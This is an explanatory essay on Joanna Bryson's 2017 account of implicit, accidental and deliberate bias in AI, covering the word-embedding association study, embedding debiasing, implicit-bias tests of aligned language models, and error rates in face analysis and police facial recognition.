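# Joanna Bryson's "Three Very Different Sources of Bias in AI" and the remedies it proposes

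## The 2017 post and the study behind it

"Three Very Different Sources of Bias in AI" is a 2017 blog post by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson about how AI systems come to treat groups of people unequally and how people can correct this. Bryson worked at the University of Bath and Princeton University around that time and later became Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. She had been publishing since 2001 on how much of a word's meaning a machine can recover from text alone. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal dates the post to July 13, 2017, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared on Adventures in Natural Intelligence ("Adventures in NI"), a blog that Bryson started in 2007 and describes on her home page as now mostly professional.

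Bryson argues that bias reaches AI systems by three routes and that each needs its own remedy. dcHR.tech's *Fixing Three Sources of Bias in AI*, a commentary from a human-resources site, quotes the post's wording for all three. In a talk covered by the trade publication DataIQ, Bryson called them implicit, accidental and deliberate. Machines absorb implicit bias from human culture, and in her FAQ on the study behind the post she proposes using explicit rules to filter the system's output. She told the software company Appian that accidental biases are the easiest to fix, in an interview whose headline describes her as having faith in due diligence. The post calls for explanation, due process and audit for every algorithm that affects people's lives, though these measures apply most directly to deliberate bias.

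| Source of bias | Wording quoted by dcHR.tech | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed ("implicit") | "unintentionally uploading the implicit human biases that pervade our culture" | Explicit rules, open to inspection, that correct what the system has learned |
| Accidental | "poorly-selected training data for machine learning, or poorly reasoned rules" | Diligence in choosing data and rules, and in testing |
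| Deliberate | "evil programmers. Or corporations, or governments" | Explanation, due process and audit |

The journal Science had published a study by Bryson and two Princeton colleagues, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan, three months earlier, on April 14, 2017, according to Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. The study concerns only absorbed bias. The researchers trained a standard program on ordinary web text, without specially selecting the text or trying to skew the result, and found human prejudices in what the program had learned. This finding is the main reason for treating absorbed bias as something other than a mistake or a plot.

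### Word embeddings and the Implicit Association Test

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which people use it. Bryson's FAQ gives the example "I need to go home and feed my", which can be followed by "cat" or "dog" but not "justice". A program that counts each word's neighbours across billions of sentences will therefore produce similar lists for "cat" and "dog" and a very different one for "justice", without needing a definition of any of them.

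The study used embeddings from a program called GloVe, which counts the words that occur within a ten-word window of each target word, then compresses those counts into about 300 numbers. In pilot work, the uncompressed counts gave much weaker results. Each word's numbers define a direction in a 300-dimensional space, and researchers compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

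The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures people's associations by their response times. Participants sort words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, they press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings swap, so flowers share a key with words like "filth" and "murder". People sort faster when the pairings match their associations, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as the strength of the association. They usually report it as an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average response times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Greenwald's flower and insect test, on 32 people, gave 1.35.

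In her April 2017 blog post, *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*, Bryson warned that it is not quite right to conclude from the test that people find flowers more pleasant than insects, because the test compares one pair of groupings with another and cannot isolate a single association.

### The arithmetic of the test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a counterpart of the IAT for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). The cosine between two words stands in for reaction time. For any target word w, the association score is its mean similarity to A minus its mean similarity to B:

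s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

effect size = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together

Suppose X is "engineer" and "programmer", Y is "librarian" and "nurse", A is a set of male words, and B is a set of female words. The numbers below are invented.

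| Target word | Mean similarity to male words | Mean similarity to female words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The mean score is 0.20 for X and −0.20 for Y, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.224, so the effect size is 0.40 ÷ 0.224, or roughly 1.79. That is close to the measure's maximum of 2.0, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the Science paper.

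The test checks whether chance could produce such a gap by pooling the target words, dividing them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counting how often a division yields a larger gap than the real one. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even the perfect separation in the example would occur one time in six at random. The study's gender tests use eight words a side, which can be divided in 12,870 ways.

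The invented numbers also show a weakness in the effect size. Adding 0.40 to all four association scores makes every occupation, including nurse, lean male, but the effect size is still 1.79. Dividing all four scores by ten doesn't change it either. The effect size measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, but not how strong the associations are or which side of neutral they fall on. *ML-EAT* (2024), which proposes a more detailed version of the test, points out that two WEATs with similar effect sizes can hide quite different patterns.

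### What the study found

Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings distributed by GloVe's makers instead of training their own. These were computed from a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), 2.2 million of them distinct. Using them gave the researchers fewer ways to influence the outcome and meant that they were testing a component already in wide use. To limit their influence further, they took their word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate. They then repeated everything with a second set of embeddings, made by a program called word2vec from about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

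| Comparison | IAT, people | WEAT, web text | WEAT, news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American/African American names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male/female names with career/family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics/arts with male/female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science/arts with male/female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
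| Young/old people's names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The first column is not on the same scale as the other two. An IAT effect size describes variation among people's response times, while a WEAT effect size describes variation among words, so the difference between 1.81 and 0.72 does not show that the web is more sexist than the people who took the test. In every row, the web-text effect has the same direction as the IAT effect. The same was true of the study's two other IAT replications, one on musical instruments and weapons and the other on mental and physical illness.

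The news column is less uniform. The preference for young people's names disappears, and the effect for African American names falls by more than half, to 0.58, which is a medium effect on the conventional scale. Caliskan and colleagues point out that many of the names are rare in the smaller collection, which makes their vectors noisy. They describe the effects in every test except the one on age as large, which fits the gender results better than the racial ones. The gender findings also look robust, since the strength of occupation words' association with gender in one set of embeddings correlates at 0.88 with its strength in the other.

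Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a study of hiring. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and found that European American names were 50 percent more likely than African American names to bring an interview offer. Using the WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues found that the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. This shows that the language contains an association that might have swayed employers, but not whether it did.

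The authors also tested whether embeddings reflect facts about the world, using a second method called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It scores each word by how much closer it is to female terms than to male ones, then compares the scores with outside statistics. For 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 United States labour data. For 50 names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, they correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census. Because the vectors cover only single words, the authors shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that could not be shortened this way. They also removed the fifth of the names whose vectors were least typical of names, because a word like "Will" has other uses. Even so, a correlation of 0.90 means that a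 straight line through the word scores accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in women's share of these jobs, although the program was trained only on text and not on employment statistics as such.

### Bias, stereotype and prejudice

These correlations explain why Bryson uses "bias" in the machine learning sense of prior information, without which no system could learn or act, rather than in the everyday sense of a fault. DataIQ quotes her definition: "biases are expectations derived from experienced regularities." In her account, part of knowing what the word "programmer" means is knowing that most programmers are male, which is an accurate expectation and also a bias in this sense.

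An employer who knows that most programmers are men holds a bias. The bias is also a stereotype, because society has decided that it does not want this regularity to last. In April 2017 Bryson hypothesized that stereotypes are simply the real-world regularities we have decided to change. The employer becomes prejudiced by acting on the bias, for example by marking down a woman's application because of it. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) applies the distinction to machines. People who mine human culture for knowledge also get its stereotypes, and they get prejudice if they then let the AI act.

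The 2016 draft used "prejudice" for any harmful bias, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Science version calls such biases "stereotyped" and keeps "prejudiced" for actions based on them. It also dropped "necessarily" from the title. Bryson later called the published article much more accurate than the draft and said that she and her coauthors were slightly mortified by parts of the earlier version.

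Despite this distinction, someone told Bryson, "You realise you just proved prejudices are true", which she called the most terrible thing anyone had said to her about the work. She answered that the study had shown only that "some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality", and gave an example of a bias that reflects no fact at all. In the IAT, people find it far easier to pair good with the right hand and bad with the left than the reverse. The Romans believed the left side of the body was bad, and although hardly anyone in Europe has believed this for centuries, the association remains in the culture.

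Her second case was a test of Korean Americans and Japanese Americans by Greenwald and colleagues. Each group paired its own names with pleasant words more easily than it did the other group's names. The two groups can't both be right about whose names are unpleasant, and Bryson took the result to mean that people like what is familiar. African Americans, however, tend to share the European American preference for European American names. Bryson suggested that the names of whichever group dominates a culture pick up pleasant associations, but said she had not yet tested the idea.

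The reply is convincing for pleasantness, where the association has no fact to match. It is less convincing for gender and work, where the association did match the labour statistics of 2015. For that case, Bryson argues that societies can decide to depart from what has been true. People decided to let women have careers "by explicit negotiation", in her words, and no record of past employment could have settled the matter. The left-hand example also somewhat strains her hypothesis that stereotypes are regularities in the real world, because the supposed badness of the left hand is not one. Her definition covers both this example and the gender case only if it includes regularities in how people talk as well as in how they live.

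### Limits of the evidence

An embedding has no test subjects. Caliskan and colleagues compare it to knowing the average association among everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how those people differ, and people who write on the web do not represent any one population. The study covers only IATs that concern general social attitudes and have usable word lists. The researchers raise the possibility that every implicit human bias leaves a trace in language, as a hypothesis for others to test.

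An association is also different from a decision. The only deployed product examined in the paper is Google Translate, which at the time turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". These were real errors, but they are only an illustration, and the paper contains no measurements of how often such errors occurred or whom they harmed. It is also uncertain whether people's associations affect their conduct. In a laboratory study cited in the 2016 draft, IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively participants behaved.

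Caliskan and colleagues think the match between the two tests makes the IAT more credible. The match could just as easily weaken the case for the IAT, by suggesting that it measures the language around people more than their personal feelings. Bryson's list of related work includes a 2012 conference paper whose title supports the second interpretation.

The study proposes, as a null hypothesis, that a person who makes a prejudiced decision is reproducing patterns picked up with the language. Anyone who wants to explain the decision by the person's explicit beliefs or by institutions should rule this out first. Bryson wrote in a footnote that the study had not shown that children do learn prejudice this way, only that they could, which makes it more probable that they do. Even "could" may be too strong, because GloVe was trained on far more text than any child will ever hear. Later evidence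 gives her view some support but does not settle the question. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared speakers of different languages and found that the gender associations in a language's word statistics strongly predict its speakers' implicit associations. They call this consistent with language shaping people's judgements, but the results would look much the same if the attitudes came first and the language followed.

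## Bias absorbed from human culture, and correction by explicit rules

Bryson starts her argument about absorbed bias with the theory that a word's meaning is exactly how people use it. A record of the contexts in which people write "flower" is therefore a record of what "flower" means. Bryson grants that this theory can seem reductionist or circular, but answers that search engines already rely on it when they find a whole website from a few words.

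If words get their meaning from how people use them, a program that learns meaning from use also learns the other regularities in people's writing. By counting the contexts in which words appear, it picks up the fact that most nurses are women in the same way it picks up the fact that cats need feeding. Stereotypes, in Bryson's sense, are the regularities that a society has decided to end. Word counts don't show which regularities are unjust or which ones a society has decided to end, so people have to identify them for the program.

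Bryson concludes that engineers should leave the learned associations in place and correct the system when it speaks or acts. Her FAQ gives two reasons for not editing the associations themselves: bias is how we know anything at all, and if we could change language, somebody would have to decide what it should become. She adds that we could still fix a machine the way people fix themselves.

### The two-part design

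The system Bryson describes has an implicit memory and an explicit one. The implicit memory consists of word embeddings, which the system uses to interpret language and draft possible sentences. Explicit rules, which people can read and examine, then filter the drafts. Her example is the sentence "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot". The embeddings supply "his" because most of the programmers in the training text are men. A rule flags the phrase as a potential problem and changes "his" to "their". The association between programmers and men stays in the embeddings, where it can still help the system understand what other people write.

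The example also shows that a rule about pronouns does not remove a stereotype conveyed by the rest of the sentence, a weakness Bryson does not discuss. The programmer still wears a tie after the pronoun is corrected, and many readers will still picture a man.

Bryson's other example is text prediction on a phone. The phone guesses the next word using a table of which words usually follow which, derived from what people have written. But it never completes certain words that people do use, because programmers blocked them separately to avoid socially unacceptable wrong guesses. Bryson considers this a simple version of the design that is already in everyday use. She suggests that human minds may be split for a similar reason, with an unconscious part that absorbs regularities and a conscious part that negotiates new ones, though she calls this "just a hypothesis".

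Programmers can rewrite a rule as soon as a society's views change, while the embeddings change only as people's writing does. Bryson expects improvements in society to reach the machines through the embeddings as well, as long as developers keep updating them.

### Removing gender from the embeddings

A rival remedy appeared in the same summer as the first draft of the Science paper. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that embeddings trained on Google News completed the title's analogy with "homemaker", and proposed repairing the embeddings themselves.

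Their method treats gender as a direction in space. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives one such direction, and nine other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", give nine more. The ten do not quite coincide, but a single direction accounts for most of what they have in common, and Bolukbasi and colleagues call it g. The part of a word's vector that lies along g is its gender component. "Neutralizing" a word w subtracts that component and stretches what remains back to length 1:

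new w = [w − (w · g) g] ÷ length of [w − (w · g) g]

Suppose the vector for "nurse" has length 1 and extends 0.6 (an invented number) along g towards "she". Subtracting that part leaves a vector of length 0.8 at right angles to g, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and dividing by 0.8 restores the length to 1. A further step, "equalizing", adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" until they are mirror images on either side of the neutral words, so "nurse" is equally close to both. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen", keep it. People have to specify these words, and the team chose 218 with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

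The repair succeeded by the team's own measures. Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 "she–he" analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6 percent after the repair. The original completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the repaired version gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed; the largest change was from 54.5 to 54.1. Bolukbasi and colleagues also addressed the objection that one should debias society instead. They replied that less biased machines might help society a little, and that machine learning should at least not amplify existing bias.

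In a July 2016 blog post, Bryson called this "awesome work" but worried about who would control it. People absorb language from whatever they read, so enough altered text could change how they talk and, to some extent, think, without their consent. She described the proposal as "injected subliminal cultural change" and asked whether technology companies should be setting the new norms. She preferred to give people measurements of their culture and let them change it deliberately. She also expected that a machine that did not use words as people do would be harder to understand, though she conceded that being obviously a machine is a form of transparency.

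The historian Ben Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, quotes another objection from the first draft of the Science paper, that embeddings pick up "the entire spectrum of human biases", not just those that somebody could list. Gender has convenient word pairs like "he" and "she", but age, disability and accent would each need their own word lists, and no one can write a list for a prejudice that no one has noticed. The objection is fair, but it also applies to explicit rules, which cover only what their writers thought of. Bryson's advantage is therefore smaller than the objection suggests. Someone writing a rule still has less to anticipate, because they have to consider only what one system might say or do, while someone editing an embedding has to consider every system that other people may build on it.

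Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) provided the best evidence that editing leaves much of the bias in place. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words with a gender by definition. After the repair, a program that sorted these words into two groups by position alone recovered their former gender with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the repair and 50 percent for guessing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words, and it identified the former gender of 4,000 others 88.88 percent of the time. They repeated both tests on a different method, which builds the embedding from scratch so as to keep gender in one removable number. There, the sorting program was 85.6 percent accurate and the classifier 96.53 percent.

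Neutralizing "nurse" moves it away from "she" but hardly changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also link with women. Gonen and Goldberg argue that real discrimination is more likely to work through such neighbouring words than through pronouns. A program that learns to sort résumés from biased past decisions could come to favour men by relying on which words are close to each other, even if no word in a résumé pointed towards "he" or "she".

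Gonen and Goldberg's finding supports but does not prove Bryson's view that no one can cut the stereotypes out cleanly. They tested two methods that share one definition of bias, and a better method might remove more. Some words also stay close together for reasons other than prejudice. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" are related for reasons that have nothing to do with men. A clustering program can't separate these associations from prejudiced ones, as one would expect from Bryson's argument.

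### Schmidt's objection to "bias is meaning"

The first draft of the Science paper claimed that "bias is identical to meaning", which is more than the argument needs. A blog post presenting the draft said that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". Schmidt, who had published a method in 2015 for removing gender from embeddings, thought this confused closeness in a vector space with meaning. A compressed table of which words occur near each other can't prove that meaning is use, because only someone who already accepts that theory would read the table as a record of meanings.

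The criticism applies to Bryson's premise about meaning, which is probably false in its strongest form, that bias and meaning are identical. If it were true, Bolukbasi and colleagues should have damaged their embedding when they removed bias from it, but the standard tests found almost no damage. Those tests do not, however, check for facts such as most programmers being men, which is the sort of information that neutralizing deletes. Bryson's case for explicit rules does not depend on bias and meaning being identical. It needs only the weaker claims that programs learn just and unjust regularities together and that word counts do not show which are which, and Schmidt disputes neither.

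Schmidt's complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. The draft called for a long-term research programme that included cognitive scientists. Schmidt replied that no one needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also wondered whether the two sides disagreed at all, since Bryson's side might only be saying that engineers should debias vectors when they use them, not when they distribute them. He wrote that this might be right, but that in most cases no one would then debias them.

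### Language models that pass direct tests

Developers did eventually add a correcting stage, but it differs from the one Bryson described. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing and absorbs its biases. Developers then "align" the model by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. As Bryson described, correction comes after the model has learned from culture. But alignment adjusts the same internal numbers that hold what the model learned from culture, so it produces no separate set of rules that people can read.

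In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how deep this correction goes by adapting the IAT to work without access to a model's embeddings. They give the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, with a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and ask it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. Complete stereotyping scores 1, an even split 0 and complete reversal −1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. In a companion test, the model makes decisions, such as which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management.

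The team put 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes to eight aligned models, including GPT-4, which did very well on existing tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to justify a stereotyped answer, GPT-4 said so 98 percent of the time. In one printed example of the word test, however, it assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared in the word associations and 19 in the decisions, where the effects were weaker. GPT-4 tended to send Ben to the management workshop, and to recommend the white candidate for an executive post and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts and none of the word lists.

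GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when its word score was one point higher, which is the distance from neutral to complete stereotyping. This probably overstates how well the word test predicts behaviour in real use, because GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt and Bai and colleagues had designed the decisions to match the words, a limitation they acknowledge. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time.

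The result for "black" and "white" needs a further qualification, because both words also name colours. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the model Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Alignment cut its agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6 to 8.13 percent, but raised the share of stereotyped word pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 would be neutral. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words, however, the aligned model's share was 38.5 percent, below neutral. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers found that alignment had made the model represent "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts as colours. They think this prevents the safeguards against racism from activating. When they replaced the model's internal representation of the two words with one from a phrase about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3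 to 71.2 percent. The trained correction therefore seems to work only when the model represents the subject as race.

Later models also show the gap that Bai and colleagues found between direct and indirect tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports it for seven models in English and Spanish. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026) applied the word test to Straattaal, a style of Dutch street speech that mixes several languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for pairing Straattaal words with names that suggest a migration background. Some of this may reflect an accurate expectation about who speaks Straattaal, which would make it a bias in Bryson's sense but not a stereotype.

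Evidence from models that write out their reasoning before they answer is more favorable to Bryson. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on 15 stereotypes with and without this step.

| Models | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
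| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's is the clearer evidence about reasoning, because the OpenAI row compares two different models. Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "health". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. In Claude and the OpenAI pair, then, a second stage reduced the associations that society disapproves of without significantly changing the ordinary ones, much as Bryson's design would. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from alignment training, but they caution that the models may only have become better at this test.

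The second stage also needs a trigger. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it largely missed the bias in them. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when prompted with "could you be wrong?"

### Overcorrection in hiring

When a person's group is obvious, recent models often reverse the biases found in human culture. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models make hiring decisions in 177 occupations about invented candidates whose profiles stated their sex, race and disability. Aligned models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black applicants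 received 32 percent fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41 percent fewer, and women 4 percent more.

Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment and found that alignment increased the advantage of women by 396 percent and of Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. These figures sound more dramatic than they are because the models hardly responded to anything in the profiles before alignment, and a model that picks almost at random can't discriminate much. Alignment also raised the weight on qualifications, by 235 to 352 percent. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the models' general responsiveness, and the disability penalty grew more slowly. Wang and colleagues link the difference between the groups to the alignment data. In the one model family whose training data is fully open,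 content that argues for equal standing is 34 percent rarer for disabled people than for women, and 40 percent rarer than for racial groups.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also reports 22 gender biases in six models across three tasks, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. It suggests overcorrection in safety training as a possible cause. Not every model fits this pattern. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates higher when a job advertisement used inclusive language, but Mistral marked them down by 1.27 points when the advertisement used coded, exclusionary wording. Some of the unevenness may come from the "reward models" that developers use to score answers during alignment. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models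 score anti-stereotypical text higher on race and religion, but stereotypical text higher on gender and professions. The two tendencies nearly cancel when averaged, which can make a reward model look neutral.

### What the tests mean for explicit rules

None of these studies tested a filter of written rules, so none refutes Bryson's remedy. They count against training a model until it sounds unprejudiced and then assuming its decisions are fair too. Overcorrection strengthens part of her case. Nobody appears to have decided that disabled applicants should lose 6 percent while women gain 13. Those differences came from training, which is close to what she feared in 2016 when she asked who would choose the new norms. A written rule might also neglect disability, but anyone who read it could see the omission.

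The results do show that Bryson's remedy, as her own example presents it, is too weak. A filter that checks individual sentences would find nothing wrong with "Ben should lead the management workshop". The prejudice is visible only across many such answers, or when swapping the names changes the answer. To catch it, the rules would have to govern decisions as well as wording, for instance by hiding names from the model or requiring the same answer whichever name appears. Such rules would still be explicit and open to inspection, but each use of a system would need its own, written by someone who knows what a fair outcome would look like in that setting.

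## Bias by mistake and bias by intent

Bryson's second source, accidental bias, covers poorly reasoned rules as well as poorly chosen data. People can read an explicit rule and still not notice that it is a bad one. *Got Bias in Your AI Bots?* (Alston, 2018) records one of her favourite examples, which involves no machine learning. Some soap dispensers gave no soap to people with darker skin, and people in South Asia ended up using toilet paper to trigger them.

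An infrared soap dispenser shines light and releases soap when enough of the light bounces back. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin or white paper, so a threshold that suits pale hands can miss dark ones. The threshold is a rule that somebody chose. Bryson says that none of the testers were Asian and that all were "incredibly Caucasian". She defines bias in general as an expectation drawn from experience, which fits the makers better than the machine because they expected every hand to look like theirs.

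Data can cause the same kind of failure without any prejudice behind it. Fast Forward Labs' *Rules to Learn By* (2018), which restates Bryson's argument for engineers, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises hamburgers with fries poorly because it was trained on too few photographs of them.

### Face analysis

The best-known evidence of accidental bias concerns programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial ones, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to judge face-analysis software, and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin. A program could therefore fail badly on darker-skinned people and still score well overall.

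Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type, and calculated error rates for each combination of the two. No program misclassified the gender of more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women reached 34.7 percent. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

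Publishing the results helped. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, the companies named in the first study had updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. But Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women, so the improvement had not reached the whole industry.

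Some widely available gender classifiers still do worst on Black women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from two image generators. DeepFace classified Black women correctly 32.5 percent of the time on one generator's faces and 58.5 percent on the other's, and InsightFace did so 39.5 and 58.5 percent of the time. The third, FairFace, was at least 95.5 percent accurate for women of every racial category. Because the faces are synthetic, these rates may not hold for photographs of real people, but FairFace's results suggest that developers can avoid the failure.

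Identifying a suspect is a different task, and mistakes there can cost more. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the program that British police use to compare pictures of unknown suspects with photographs of people taken in custody. The program scores each comparison and can list only the candidates above a chosen threshold. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,914 of its searches, the person in the picture was not in the database, so every candidate above the threshold was a mistake. With the threshold at 0.8, the program made such mistakes at these rates:

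| Person in the picture | Searches that returned a wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Male | 1.5% |
| Female | 3.8% |
| Black male | 0.4% |
| Black female | 9.9% |

The error rate for white people rests on very few mistakes. Even if all 3,914 searches had been for white people, 0.04 percent of them would be fewer than two. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore not very reliable, but one wrong result in ten searches for Black women is still far more than almost none. With the threshold at 0.9, the program returned no wrong candidates, but it also missed more of the right ones. It put the correct person first in 91.9 percent of the searches where that person was in the database, compared with 99.91 percent without a threshold.

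These mistakes harm the people whom the program wrongly lists as candidates. They do not directly harm the person in the picture, who isn't in the database. The test may understate how often such mistakes happen at a given threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the police database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test did, and a larger database offers more chances of a false match.

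### Testing, logging and iterating

Bryson's remedy for accidental bias is careful engineering. Developers test the system on different kinds of people before release, log what it does afterwards, and use the logs to find and correct biases the tests missed. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, lists the records she wants organisations to keep: who wrote which code, when and why, which software and data they used, and how they tested and monitored the result. An organisation that could not prove it had taken this care would be liable for the damage its system caused.

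Bryson does not expect tests to catch everything. In a talk covered by DataIQ, she said that anyone at Facebook could edit almost any of the company's code, while other programs constantly checked for unwanted behaviour. She reasoned that developers know they will make mistakes, so they can keep looking for them.

Bryson calls accidental biases the easiest to fix because developers can inspect a machine more readily than a mind. After a crash, she told Alston, engineers can read a self-driving car's logs to see what it detected and why it acted as it did, but it is harder to find the causes of a person's implicit bias. A second reason, which she does not give, is that almost everyone already agrees that a soap dispenser should give soap to whoever wants it, whereas correcting an absorbed bias means deciding which associations a society wants to keep.

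Bryson's slides for *There Is No AI Ethics The Human Origins of Machine Prejudice* attribute accidental bias to "insufficiently diverse development teams" and recommend a more diverse workforce, but Bryson doubts that this is enough. In another talk, reported by DataIQ, she said, "We're all victims of our culture, so we need to work a little harder."

A varied team is better at catching failures that its members experience themselves. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told the United States Congress that she took up the subject after face-analysis software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. A team of people like her would have noticed that fault quickly, but might still have missed one that affected only children.

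Testers also have to know which groups to compare. Buolamwini described a study of 24 leading pedestrian detection methods, which missed children and adults at significantly different rates, and cited it as a case of software failing children more. She also described how Uber checked drivers' identities by comparing new photographs with old ones. One transgender driver reported more than 100 such checks in 18 months and lost access to the app because the photographs did not match. A tester who compared men with women, or Black drivers with white drivers, could have missed this problem.

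Testers can choose the right categories and still be misled if they look at them one at a time. In the police test, Black people as a group had a high rate of wrong results, but the rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, below the average for men. Black women accounted for almost all the excess. Finding such patterns requires many more volunteers. Two genders, three ethnic groups and the laboratory's four age bands make 24 combinations, which leaves about 16 volunteers for each. The laboratory did not test for disability.

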